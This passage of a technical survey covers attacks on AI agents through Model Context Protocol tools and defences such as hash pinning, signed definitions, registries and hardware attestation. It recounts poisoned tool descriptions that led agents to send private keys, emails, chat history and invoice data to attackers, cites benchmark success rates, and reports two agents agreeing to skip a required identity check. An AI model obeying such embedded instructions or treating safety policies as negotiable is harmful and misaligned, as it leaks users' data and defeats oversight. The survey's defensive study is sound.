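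The company tested poisoned descriptions on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A tool that supposedly added two numbers caused the agent to read private keys and a settings file and send their contents to the tool's server. Cursor prompted the user to confirm the call, but the window did not show the full arguments. In another test, the description of the arithmetic tool changed how the agent used a trusted email tool from a different server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, regardless of the recipient the user had named.

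Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack that changed a tool's description after the user had approved it. The agent could read the user's WhatsApp messages through a trusted server, and was also connected to a second server offering a tool for random facts. The user approved this tool based on a harmless description. When the second server restarted, it supplied a different description that led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker through the trusted WhatsApp tool. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent worked with messages that were already decrypted.

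Nothing compared the approved tool description with the current one. A hash of the server's package would not have revealed the change, because the program was the same at both launches. Isolating the malicious server would not have helped either, since the agent never had to call its tool. These demonstrations used the company's own set-up, so they show that the attack can work, but not how often it succeeds or whether criminals have used it.

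The company also tried putting the instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message. This took more work than changing a tool description, but the agent still leaked the user's contacts. No tool definition changed in that test, so pinning definitions would not have prevented the leak.

### Cursor's approval by name

To start a local MCP server, Cursor reads a configuration file that gives the server's name, the command that runs it and the command's arguments. Developers often share this file in a project's repository. When Cursor found a new entry, it asked the user for approval before running the command.

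In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor tied a user's approval of a Model Context Protocol entry to the entry's name alone. If somebody with write access to the repository later changed the command or its arguments, Cursor ran the new command each time the user opened the project, without asking for approval again. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Tenable lists a severity score of 7.2 and reports that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

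This change was made to the instruction that decides which program to start, one step before the tool definitions are presented. A hash of the definitions would not have been a reliable defence, because a malicious program can present the same definitions as the genuine one, and it is already running when it does so. Cursor needed to check the whole configuration entry for changes before starting anything, and could have done so because the file was on the user's computer.

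Since version 1.3, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval request. This is safe but produces a false alarm whenever somebody tidies the file. The check also covers only the entry's text, so if the entry runs the latest version of a package, the package's publisher can replace the program without triggering a new request.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies, turned out to be copying the messages to an outside server. The package came from npm, a public site for JavaScript software. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server there before.

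Koi, the security company that found the copying, reports that the first 15 versions worked as users expected. The only change in version 1.0.16 was a line of code that added a hidden recipient to every email. An agent would have seen the same tool, with the same inputs and a normal result. A hash of the tool's definition would have been the same before and after the update.

Users could have detected the change by pinning the package's version and hash, and reading the code before accepting version 1.0.16. Pinning the name did not protect them, because an impostor had owned it from the beginning. Removing the package from npm did not stop the copies already running on users' machines.

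The theft of email is well documented, but the number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily, which it called a guess. It put downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that 20% led to active use, and multiplied the resulting 300 organisations by 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September and gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. This total is hard to reconcile with a steady 1,500 a week over a long period, and downloads also include automated copies that nobody uses.

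### Microsoft's account of a changed description

In a June article, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a finance team's agent. The agent handled supplier invoices with three tools, including a third-party one that checked bank details. The team's service owner had approved this tool for production without a separate security review.

The tool's developer then changed its description but not its name or its summary for users. The new description contained an instruction for the agent to include a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices whenever it checked a supplier. An analyst who asked a routine question received a normal answer, while the server recorded the invoice data and passed it to the attacker. The agent had permission for each step, so an ordinary access check would have allowed it.

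A client that hashed only the name and the user-facing summary would have missed this change. The hash has to include every part of the definition that the model reads.

Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it identifies no victim and gives no count. Its account reads more like a composite than a record of one incident. PolicyLayer (2026), a security vendor's reference page, reported in April that its author had found no publicly named victim of a definition changed after approval. The evidence for real attacks is therefore much stronger for changed programs, because of postmark-mcp, than for changed definitions. Attacks that change definitions may be rare, or they may usually go unnoticed because few clients keep the old definition for comparison.

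### How often models obeyed a poisoned description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow malicious instructions in a tool's description. They collected 353 genuine tools from 45 MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models, checking each case by hand. Each case combined an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's definition in the model's context beside the server's genuine definitions and recorded which tool the model tried to call.

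An attack counted as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the malicious instruction. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%.

| What the poisoned description did | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Changed an argument of a genuine call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Posed as a common tool and redirected the model when the user needed it | 36.7% |
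| Posed as a background check that applied to other tools | 26.7% |

Attacks that changed only one argument may have worked best because the model still called the tool the user wanted. A user who approves tool calls by name would probably also miss the change.

More reasoning made models more vulnerable. Qwen3-32B followed the malicious instruction in 58.5% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 23.7% with it off. Models almost never recognised the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, so the success rate understates how often a tool description changed what the model did.

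These results are for models from 2025 or earlier and should not be used as estimates for the models of late 2026. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, as its three types of attack add up to 1,497 cases instead of 1,348. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper that reported success rates of up to 84.2% across 12 agents with automatically generated attacks. That figure should be compared with MCPTox's maximum of 72.8%, though the two studies used different attacks and agents.

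MCPTox tested tool descriptions that were malicious from the start, not ones that changed after approval. The distinction makes little difference to the model, which normally reads only the current definition, but it matters for the defence. If a harmless definition had been changed after approval, a client that had pinned the original could have stopped the attack before the model read the poisoned version.

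### Pinning definitions and asking again

Invariant Labs recommended that clients pin tools with a hash. The client stores a hash at approval and later uses a definition only if it matches:

H(Canon(current definition)) = H(Canon(approved definition))

Canon again writes the fields in one fixed format and must keep all the text, including descriptions inside the input schema. If the client follows a reference from the schema to another document, it must hash that document too.

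A match proves that the model is about to read the text the user approved, but not that the user understood it or that the server's program is unchanged. The approval window also has to show the full definition, because a user who saw only a summary has not meaningfully approved the rest.

The client should compare a tool's definition with the approved version before the definition enters the model's context. In both MCPTox and the WhatsApp demonstration, the poisoned tool caused harm without the agent calling it, so a check at call time would have come too late. For the same reason, when a new tool appears on an approved server's list, the client has to withhold it from the model until the user has seen it. The client should also give the model the same copy it hashed, instead of fetching the list again after the check. Li and colleagues' direct loader does this with model weights.

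Hashing each tool definition separately is better than hashing the whole list, because the list's hash can change when no definition has. Servers should return tools in a consistent order but do not have to, and they can show different tools to users with different permissions. Long lists arrive in pages that may be generated at different times, so a tool can appear twice or not at all.

Pinning is the easiest remedy to introduce because only the client's developer has to adopt it. In *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026), security practitioners complain that MCP itself has no version numbers for tools, no content hashes and no stored copy of what the user approved. The MCP project's list of changes for July 2026 includes none of these, so each client still has to build its own check.

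Ordinary updates cause many false alarms. A developer may correct a spelling mistake, clarify an argument's description or add an option. Suppose an agent uses 120 tools and each definition changes once every 60 days on average. The user then gets two approval requests a day, nearly all for harmless changes, and will probably stop reading them. The number of requests grows with every server the user adds.

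Tool lists also change without a new release. Users in *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describe servers that offer more tools after a login or detecting the type of project. The July 2026 rules should reduce this, because a list may now depend on the user's credentials but must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

A client can make the remaining requests easier to judge by showing only the words that changed and combining the changes from one release into a single request. In a company, it makes more sense for one trained reviewer to approve each change for everybody. Microsoft advises reviewing changed descriptions as carefully as changes to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Letting a language model approve changes by itself would be unwise, because the models in MCPTox seldom recognised a malicious description.

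### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which the tool's provider signs every definition. ETDI adds a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, and the signature covers them along with the name, description and schemas.

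When an ETDI client receives a definition, it does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version is the same as the approved one, it compares the hashes. A difference means that somebody changed the content without changing the version, and the client asks again.
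4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the new version.
5. If the version is older, it follows its own policy, which may be to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.
6. It stores the approved version, hash and permissions.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the provider's key approved the text. Checking signatures could have exposed postmark-mcp as an impostor if the client knew Postmark's real key and required it. It would not have helped against the developer Microsoft describes, who could have signed the malicious description properly. A client can protect against that case by asking for approval again when the description changes, which it can detect with a plain hash.

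ETDI is also meant to cover the program behind the tool. The signed definition can include a hash of the server's interface contract, a document listing the requests a service accepts and the answers it gives. Bhatt and colleagues argue that changing the contract would produce a new hash and require a new version, so the user would see changes behind the tool.

This works when an honest provider changes the interface contract. However, the contract does not contain the program's code, and the provider supplies the hash. The line of code that copied emails in postmark-mcp required no change to what the tool accepted or returned. The same problem arises in Bhatt and colleagues' own example, a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly makes it upload financial documents while still presenting it as version 1.0. ETDI's rules would require a new version for this behaviour, but a provider who wanted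 to hide it could keep serving the old signed definition, and the client would find nothing wrong with that definition.

ETDI needs wider adoption than pinning because providers have to sign their definitions and protect their keys, clients have to verify the signatures, and someone has to distribute the public keys. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping the public keys with the application or using a registry. They also describe a version built on OAuth, a common standard for granting one service access to another, and have published a demonstration in a modified MCP library.

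The client still asks the user to approve every new version, including ordinary updates. The version number and signature help the user distinguish a normal release from tampering. A client could automatically accept new versions that have the same signer and need no extra permissions. That would remove most false alarms, but it would also have accepted the changed description in Microsoft's account if the tool's existing permissions were enough. Automatic acceptance therefore suits tools from a provider the user trusts completely, and few third-party tools come from one.

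### Registries and lists of approved servers

Most users cannot review a tool's code, so an organisation can review it for them and publish the results in a registry. Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP servers, suggests that the maintainers of a curated registry could check each tool's annotations against its source code. A client could then rely on a "read-only" label that it would otherwise have to ignore. Microsoft recommends that companies keep a list of approved publishers and servers, and enable only the tools each agent needs.

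A registry entry proves that somebody accepted a server under certain conditions. How useful the entry is depends on whether it identifies an exact version. The npm registry, for example, listed the harmless and malicious versions of postmark-mcp under one name. In Microsoft's account, the finance team had already approved the server that later received the invoice data. An entry should therefore contain the hash of each definition and, for software that users install, the hash of the package.

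A reviewer can inspect source code supplied by a remote server's provider, but the registry cannot verify that the provider's machine runs that code. The registry can compare the server's current definitions with the reviewed ones, but this comparison detects only changes to the definitions.

A public registry could also make targeted attacks riskier for the attacker. Invariant Labs noted that a malicious server could change its description briefly or only for selected users. A transparency log of definitions would force the attacker to leave a public entry first, as Meta's log does for CVM images.

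The registry's operator has to review submissions, providers have to submit their updates, and clients have to refuse definitions that the registry has not reviewed. If a provider updates a remote server before the review is finished, clients will reject the changed tool even if it is harmless. Providers can avoid this by submitting updates early, though an urgent security fix may not leave time for that. Installed packages are easier to handle because users can keep running the reviewed version until the new one has been reviewed.

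### Running the tool server in an attested environment

To detect a changed program on a remote machine, the client needs evidence that the server's operator cannot forge. The operator could run the MCP server in a CVM and publish the server's source code with a reproducible build. Before sending any data, the client would check a fresh quote against the digest of the reviewed build. An email tool with one added line of code would have a different digest, and the client would refuse it even though its definition had not changed.

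The quote would establish which program image received the request, but it would cover the tool definitions only if they were part of that image. A server that fetched its descriptions from a database after launch could change them without changing the image's digest, so the client should still pin the definitions. The server would also need to block every other secondary load path, such as package downloads at run time.

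The July 2026 version of MCP makes attesting the server harder because a load balancer can now send any request to any of several machines running copies of the server. A quote from one machine does not cover the next, so the client would have to check a quote for every new connection. MCP requests sent over the web also carry the tool's name in a header so that a gateway can route them. The encrypted connection normally has to end at the gateway for it to read that header, so the gateway can read the rest of the request too. The client would then need to verify the gateway as well, or encrypt the contents separately for the attested server.

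For this remedy to work, the operator needs suitable hardware and has to publish the build, and the client needs a verifier and a list of accepted digests. MCP's rules for tools do not describe how to exchange attestation quotes, so the two would also have to agree on a method. This much work is realistic for a company that sends confidential data to a few important tools, but not for somebody who tries a new tool every day.

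Clients with a fixed list of digests would reject the server after every software update, even a routine update to a library the tool hardly uses, until somebody added the new digest. Meta's approach avoids this interruption by accepting any image with a current log entry, but the client then relies on reviewers to examine new entries, possibly after it has already sent data to the new version.

Many tools also have to pass data to a service outside the CVM. An email tool must hand the message to a mail server, and the quote does not cover what happens there. A reviewer still has to read the source code to check whether the tool adds a hidden recipient before sending.

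## Proposals to attest an agent's whole tool set

Pinning every tool definition a client receives doesn't reveal which other tools an agent has. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes a hardware attestation that covers an agent's complete tool set. Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote in April that nobody had deployed a solution for tools an agent loads while it runs. Meta already attests the models and prompts its machines load after the launch measurement, but an agent may also acquire tools mid-conversation from companies its operator doesn't control.

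### Three tools at the start and a fourth later

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the agent's tool set at start-up. The operator chooses a set of functions, interfaces or plugins, includes them in the initial measurement and allows no others until the session ends. Another organisation could then use a single report to check the agent's software, model weights and tools. Kurtz and Krawiecka call the idea speculative and have not built it.

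Suppose an office agent has three tools, which search company files, summarise documents and send email. In the toy hash from the first section, the agent's software and model together have the digest 12, and the tools have the digests 30, 5 and 20. The launch register goes from 12 to 13, then to 96, and finally to 86. A partner company that trusts this build can accept the value 86 and know which tools the agent has.

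Halfway through the session, the user asks for some expenses in euros, so the agent needs a currency converter, whose digest is 41. The operator has three options.

| Response | Launch register | Run-time register | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the converter | 86 | 0 | The session continues without it |
| Restart with four tools | 37 | 0 | The partner has to verify the agent again, and unsaved work is lost |
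| Measure the converter and admit it | 86 | 41 | The session continues, but the partner needs a new quote |

Kurtz and Krawiecka's design allows only the first two. They chose it partly because, unlike the third option, it doesn't need a program to check and admit tools at run time. The third option also relies on the partner reading both registers, because the launch register still holds 86 after the converter is loaded.

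Refusing new tools suits an agent with a narrow job and access to sensitive data. Restarting to add a tool is reasonable if the tools change once a week, but would be tiresome for a general assistant that needs a new one every hour. Measuring each tool on admission works for such an assistant only if the partner can check the new quote before the tool receives any data.

The partner also has to know which register values to accept. A catalogue of 20 optional tools allows 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets, even if the tools always load in the same order, and that is too many values to approve one by one. As with measured boot, a log of the individual digests would let the verifier approve each tool separately.

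### Partial versions

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation with a similar check. Just before the agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses the request if anything differs. The monitor identifies each tool by its module and function name, so altered code under the same names could pass. The checks run inside the same process and produce no signed report for an outsider. The monitor also doesn't check any other agent that the request later reaches.

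There is no settled format for a report that attests an agent's whole tool set. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes fields for a model's hash and the web addresses an agent may call, but leaves attestation of prompts and tools to future work.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for admitting tool servers after start-up, which ships in products from Metere's company, Enclawed. Before an agent first uses a server, the agent's application fetches a signed statement from the server and checks the signer against a fixed list of keys. The application also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server, so if a server for reading email starts to offer a tool that deletes messages, the agent cannot call it.

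Metere had a language model invent tool names that might get past the list. The application accepts only exact matches, so, as expected, it rejected all 27,025 distinct attempts. Metere says the system does not prevent a permitted tool from doing something harmful, which is a harder problem. The signed statement identifies the server and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, but contains no measurement of the tools' code. Google's email server publishes no such statement, so the application relies on its own signed extension for that server.

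### What a fixed, measured set would prove

Under Kurtz and Krawiecka's proposal, a valid report would show that nobody had altered the tools since a reviewer signed them, and that the agent could use no others. It would not show that the tools suited the task. For example, an agent that only summarises documents does not need to send email, but the measurement would be just as valid if its tool set included an email tool.

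The report also would not show that the signed code was sound. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that this assurance is only as good as the signer's review. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes recording the depth of that review in a skill's signed manifest as one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. At the declared level, a signer has examined the skill and vouches for the limits on what it does. The formal level requires a machine-checkable proof and was still an aspiration in May. A client could use these levels to require more evidence for a payment tool than for a currency converter.

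Two kinds of tool would weaken even a guarantee that the tool set is closed. If a tool runs on another company's server, the agent's measurement leaves out the server's program. If a measured tool runs any code the model writes, the agent can in effect build new tools during the session. The tool set's measurements would stay the same, just as a Python interpreter's measurement is the same whichever script it runs.

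### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe a composition problem, in which tools that are each acceptable alone combine to give an agent an ability that nobody approved. In their example, an agent assembles legitimate, attested components into a way to steal data. The office agent could do this with its original three tools, even if each worked as its reviewer expected. It could search the company's files for salaries, summarise them and email the summary to an outsider.

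Reviewing every combination of tools in advance becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. A set of n tools has 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more, so four tools have 11 and 20 have 1,048,555. A reviewer could still examine the 190 pairs among 20 tools, which would catch obvious dangers such as pairing a tool that reads secrets with one that sends messages. But whether a pair is dangerous often depends on the data and the recipient, which the reviewer doesn't know when the agent starts.

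Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore propose a risk score for each request during the session. The score would combine the sensitivity of the data, how hard the action is to reverse, how unusual the request is for that agent, and how well it fits the assigned task. An email sending financial projections to an outside address at an odd hour would score higher than an ordinary message, even though both use the same tool and permission. They offer the four factors as a starting point for research and have not tested them.

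### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Kurtz and Krawiecka cite the Trusted Agent Platform (TAP) as evidence that hardware attestation can work for agents. Bodea, Misono and colleagues, who designed TAP, use the name for the lower layer of a larger system called Omega (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025).

Omega runs many agents in one CVM, because a separate CVM for each agent took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's processors support only about 500 CVMs per server. Like PS-UIE, the file-checking design described earlier, Omega uses AMD's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The TAP and the orchestrator, which manages the agents, run at the next level, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest. Each agent has its own sandbox without direct network access, so it can reach a tool only through the orchestrator and the TAP.

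To avoid measuring everything for every request, Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation:

1. On first contact, the user sends a nonce. Omega returns a signed processor report that covers the nonce, the GPU's own report and a public key, along with measurements of the boot software.
2. The user checks this evidence and agrees on an encryption key with Omega. They do this only once.
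3. When somebody first uses an application, Omega fetches its code, models, adapters and policy from a registry. It measures each of them and keeps the results in protected memory.
4. After each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in a report to the user.

Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. Repeating all of it for ten requests would take 257 seconds, but reusing the stored measurements cuts the total to about 27.5. Reuse is safe as long as the measured components stay the same. Bodea and colleagues assume that they do, and do not try to defend against components that an attacker compromises after Omega validates them.

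The final report covers more of the system than a launch digest does, because it identifies the model, the adapters and the agent's code. It covers external tools less well. Bodea and colleagues list "tool attestation" as Omega's protection against poisoned tools. For tools, however, the protocol they describe measures the policy that sets which ones the agent may call, not the programs that the tool servers run. A user can learn from the report that the agent was limited to a tool called market_data, but not what code ran when the agent called it.

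### Checking each tool call

When an agent calls a tool or another agent, Omega's orchestrator checks the message against the policy before passing it on. A policy can list the permitted servers and functions, restrict the arguments, limit the number of calls or require the user's consent. The agent cannot change the outcome because the check runs outside its sandbox. The orchestrator records the call and the decision in a tamper-evident log, and the user receives the relevant entries with the result.

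This is a practical answer to part of the composition problem. The operator of the office agent could restrict email to a list of approved addresses. The agent then could not email salaries to an outsider, whatever sequence of tools it had used to collect them. It could still email them to an approved colleague who should not see them, so the policy's effectiveness depends on how well its author understands the job.

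Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on five kinds of attack, using simulated tools and 20 user prompts for each kind. Each attack placed a malicious instruction in the model's context, meant to make it misuse a tool. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B misused a tool, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Without a policy | With a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
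| Repeat a legitimate action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Alter a step, such as the amount of a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses the altered step |

The zeros show that the filter worked, but Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy to stop an attack they already knew, which an operator can't do. The last result also depends on a person noticing that a $125 payment has become $1,125.

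The user's task sometimes still failed after an attack was blocked. GPT OSS made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions and 71.2% with the malicious instruction present. Turning the policy on raised this to 81%, because some models tried again after the orchestrator refused a call. A small DeepSeek model made the correct call for 76% of prompts normally, 18.3% with the malicious instruction and only 27.3% once the policy was on.

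Omega starts an agent in roughly a tenth of a second, about 181 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine (CVM) would. Each turn of an agent's work took 5 to 20% less time than with separate CVMs, but 36% more than in ordinary containers without confidential computing. Checking a call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, a small addition to the 1.67 seconds the model took to answer.

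The prototype lacked two of Omega's main protections, isolation by privilege level and measured boot, so the tests provide evidence about speed and the policy filter but not about whether one agent could break into another or tamper with the orchestrator. Bodea and colleagues estimated that switching privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. They also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof covers the protocol's design and assumes that the hardware and the connection to the registry are secure.

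### Tying a record of actions to the hardware

Omega's log helps people find out afterwards what an agent did. But any log that an agent's own software writes may be false if somebody has replaced that software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes tying each record to a hardware quote. The record contains the action, who authorised it and the outcome. The software hashes the outcome, combines the hash with a fresh nonce from the verifier, and has the TPM include the result in a signed quote of its registers.

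A reviewer uses the record to decide whether the action was authorised, was unauthorised or can't be classified as either. The reviewer separately uses the quote to decide whether the platform was attested, contested or expired, where "contested" means that the measurements differ from the expected ones. An action can therefore be validly authorised and still come from a machine that was running a different model.

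Sokolov tried this with a software imitation of a TPM.

| What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The digest that stood for the model | Contested |
| The nonce, while reusing an old quote | Expired |
| The recorded outcome, while keeping the quote | Rejected |

These results show that the parts fit together, but the tests did not cover a real machine, and the model's digest was a made-up value rather than the hash of a model file. The made-up digest matters because, as Sokolov acknowledges, a quote can confirm a particular model version only if the platform has measured the model file, which not every deployment does.

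In August Sokolov submitted a further version to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026). In its example, a person lets an agent pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The record contains digests of that permission, the payment instruction and the payment service's answer, and a reference to the platform's evidence. The recipient still has to check that the amount is within the limit and that nobody has used the record before.

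The draft also reports a test in which an open-source verifier accepted the good platform and rejected both a changed measurement and an altered quote. But the verifier did not compare nonces, so it could not have detected an old quote by itself.

Sokolov notes that the hardware does not observe the action. If the agent's software records a payment that never happened, the TPM will sign the hash of that record too. An auditor needs the bank's own records to check whether the money moved.

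The link to the platform holds even when the model chooses its words partly at random. However, this randomness prevents an auditor from checking an answer by running the model again, because the second run may give a different answer. To repeat the answer exactly, the auditor would need the settings and the state of the random-number generator, and hardware that does the arithmetic in the same order.

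### When attesting the code is enough

One could argue that all of this is unnecessary for ordinary software. If the code is fixed and a reviewer has understood it, a client that sees a matching measurement knows how the program will behave. Kurtz and Krawiecka accept this for programs whose behaviour is fully specified when the machine measures them. The currency converter is an example. It always gives the same answer for the same amount and exchange rate, and no message can make it read a salary file unless it has a bug.

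An agent's model differs from the code of an ordinary service. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) attributes this to randomness, since the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) gives a better explanation. An ordinary service keeps data separate from the code that controls what happens next, but an agent's model chooses which tool to call after reading its input, so a sentence in a document can redirect it. Removing the randomness would not prevent this, because a fully predictable model could follow the same malicious instruction every time.

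Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025 that let one malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data without any action by the user. A valid attestation of Copilot's code and model would not have prevented the attack, because the attack changed neither. It would still have had some value in ruling out a tampered model as the cause.

Attesting fixed code helps with an agent if that code stands between the model and its tools. Omega's policy check works this way. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a simpler program, a public wrapper that handles everything entering and leaving a private agent. The hardware measures the wrapper and signs a hash of each response, so the user knows, without seeing the agent's prompts or code, that the response passed through the published wrapper.

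Such a filter has to be separate from the model. In an experiment described by Kurtz and Krawiecka, two agents had a policy of verifying each other's identity, but in one run they agreed that only one of them would verify the other. The models had apparently treated the policy as negotiable. A short program that refuses unverified connections would have enforced the check regardless of what the agents agreed.

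A client can rely on the limits that an attested filter enforces. If the filter blocks payments above 500 euros or to unlisted suppliers, the client knows that the agent cannot make such a payment through it. The client still cannot tell whether a permitted payment of 400 euros was the one the user wanted.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Its system, AEGIS, also looks for patterns across several agents, which could expose a theft divided among them. This brings attestation closer to behaviour, provided that somebody can express the job as rules. An instruction such as "send only what the client needs" is harder to check than a simple one such as "use no files outside this project".

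Kurtz and Krawiecka propose having a second model judge whether requests scored as risky match the task. They say this model must be isolated from the agent's reasoning so that an instruction that misled the agent cannot also mislead it. But their design gives the second model the agent's current context, which may contain that instruction. Attesting the second model would confirm which weights made the judgement, but not whether the same instruction had misled both models.

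## Measuring again after start-up

An agent can run for weeks after its software and tools have passed a check, and an attacker may take over the machine during that time. Repeating the measurements can reveal the takeover. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a confidential virtual machine could be checked about once a minute, so that a machine trusted after one check can lose that trust if it fails a later one.

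The framework comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. The public review draft, version 0.9.6, is dated May 2026, and MITRE plans a final specification after the review. Two companies, Invary and Fr0ntierX, helped write the draft, and both could gain business if customers start to demand continuous attestation. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) names Invary's kernel monitor as an example of a service that performs one of the checks, although the framework does not require any particular product. The annex lists testing the protections against a working implementation as future work, so the framework is still a design without test results.

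### Three layers of evidence

| Layer | Main evidence | When the machine collects it | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Signed hardware report, firmware versions, boot measurements | Mainly at boot | Pass or fail |
| Software image | Hashes and signatures of containers, models and settings | At boot and when containers start or change | Pass or fail |
| Running state | Kernel structures, new programs, processes and network connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

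A failure in any layer makes the overall verdict a failure. An alert warns the organisation that relies on the machine but does not withdraw trust. An operator can start with the first layer and add the others later, but must disclose which ones are active.

The third layer checks the kernel for signs of a rootkit, malicious code that hides there. It hashes the system call table, which lists the functions the kernel runs when programs request something, such as access to a file. A rootkit can intercept these requests by changing an entry in the table. The check also hashes the table that directs hardware interrupts and compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. A more thorough version examines the kernel's data structures in memory. Spina and colleagues warn that an attacker can also intercept kernel functions with Linux's tracing features, which leaves both tables and the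 module list unchanged. To detect this, the check also has to list the active tracing hooks.

For processes, the third layer uses IMA's log of files and small eBPF programs in the kernel. They record each new process, outgoing connection and pattern of system calls, and the machine compares these with an expected profile. An operator can begin in a learning mode that only raises alerts. This avoids needless shutdowns, but if a malicious plugin is running while the operator builds the profile, the profile may include its behaviour as normal.

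The draft's controls for AI systems also include hashes of system prompts and safety filters, and a required signed list of the document sources a model may search. Weights can exceed 100 GB, so instead of hashing them separately at boot, the machine uses authenticated encryption to check them as it decrypts them. The AI controls don't list adapters or tool definitions, though an operator could add their hashes to the approved image.

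### Sending a verdict instead of the evidence

Spina and colleagues use the term "split verifier" for a design in which one program gathers the evidence and another, the appraiser, compares it with the reference values. Both programs run inside the CVM, or the appraiser runs at a higher privilege level of the same protected machine. A publisher then sends the signed verdict to the organisation that relies on it.

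This arrangement is useful because a kernel check may read gigabytes of memory, too much to send every minute, and process lists could reveal private information. But it requires the relying party to trust the appraiser. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered or badly configured appraiser could sign false passes, and they recommend measuring its policy file as part of the software image.

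An attacker might also try to stop the machine from reporting a failed check. If no valid message arrives within two checking intervals, the relying party treats the machine as untrusted. Each message carries a number that only increases, so the attacker can't substitute an old passing result.

### Following a plugin through the layers

In the first section's example, a server on its third day downloads a plugin that can read customers' prompts. The platform layer would not detect the plugin, because the firmware and the boot measurements stay the same. The other layers might detect it, depending on how it arrives and what it does.

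| What the plugin does | Layer that could detect it | When | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in a new, unlisted container | Software image | When the container starts | Fail |
| Loads an unlisted compiled library | Running state, through IMA | IMA logs it at once, and the next check assesses it | Alert or fail |
| Contacts an unlisted address | Running state, through eBPF | At once if a filter blocks it, otherwise at the next check | Alert or fail |
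| Inserts a kernel module | Running state, in the kernel | At the next check | Fail |
| Adds only Python files and behaves like the server | Possibly none | Possibly never | Pass |

The last row matters most for vLLM, whose plugins are Python packages. Spina and colleagues accept that IMA may miss scripts that a program loads while it runs, and recommend watching the program's behaviour as well. But this might not detect a plugin that collects prompts and returns them to an attacker who connects as an ordinary customer, because the server would start no unusual process and make no forbidden connection.

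After a failure, the relying party can block traffic to the machine and stop releasing keys to it. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the machine instead of repairing it. None of these steps recovers prompts that the plugin has already sent elsewhere. An end user sees less than the operator, but a service that uses all three layers must let users query its current status. An app could check that status before sending a particularly sensitive prompt.

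### Evidence about workloads that start after boot

In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) explain why the processor's own evidence doesn't cover such a plugin. The launch digest covers the virtual firmware, and in some configurations the kernel and initial file system, but not containers that software in the guest starts later. On Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, an administrator can have extra containers added automatically to a customer's workload without changing the launch digest the customer receives.

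IMA could record some of these programs, but it keeps one log for the whole machine. If several customers share a CVM, each would see the others' activity. Galanou and colleagues therefore built a system that gives each customer evidence about their own workload:

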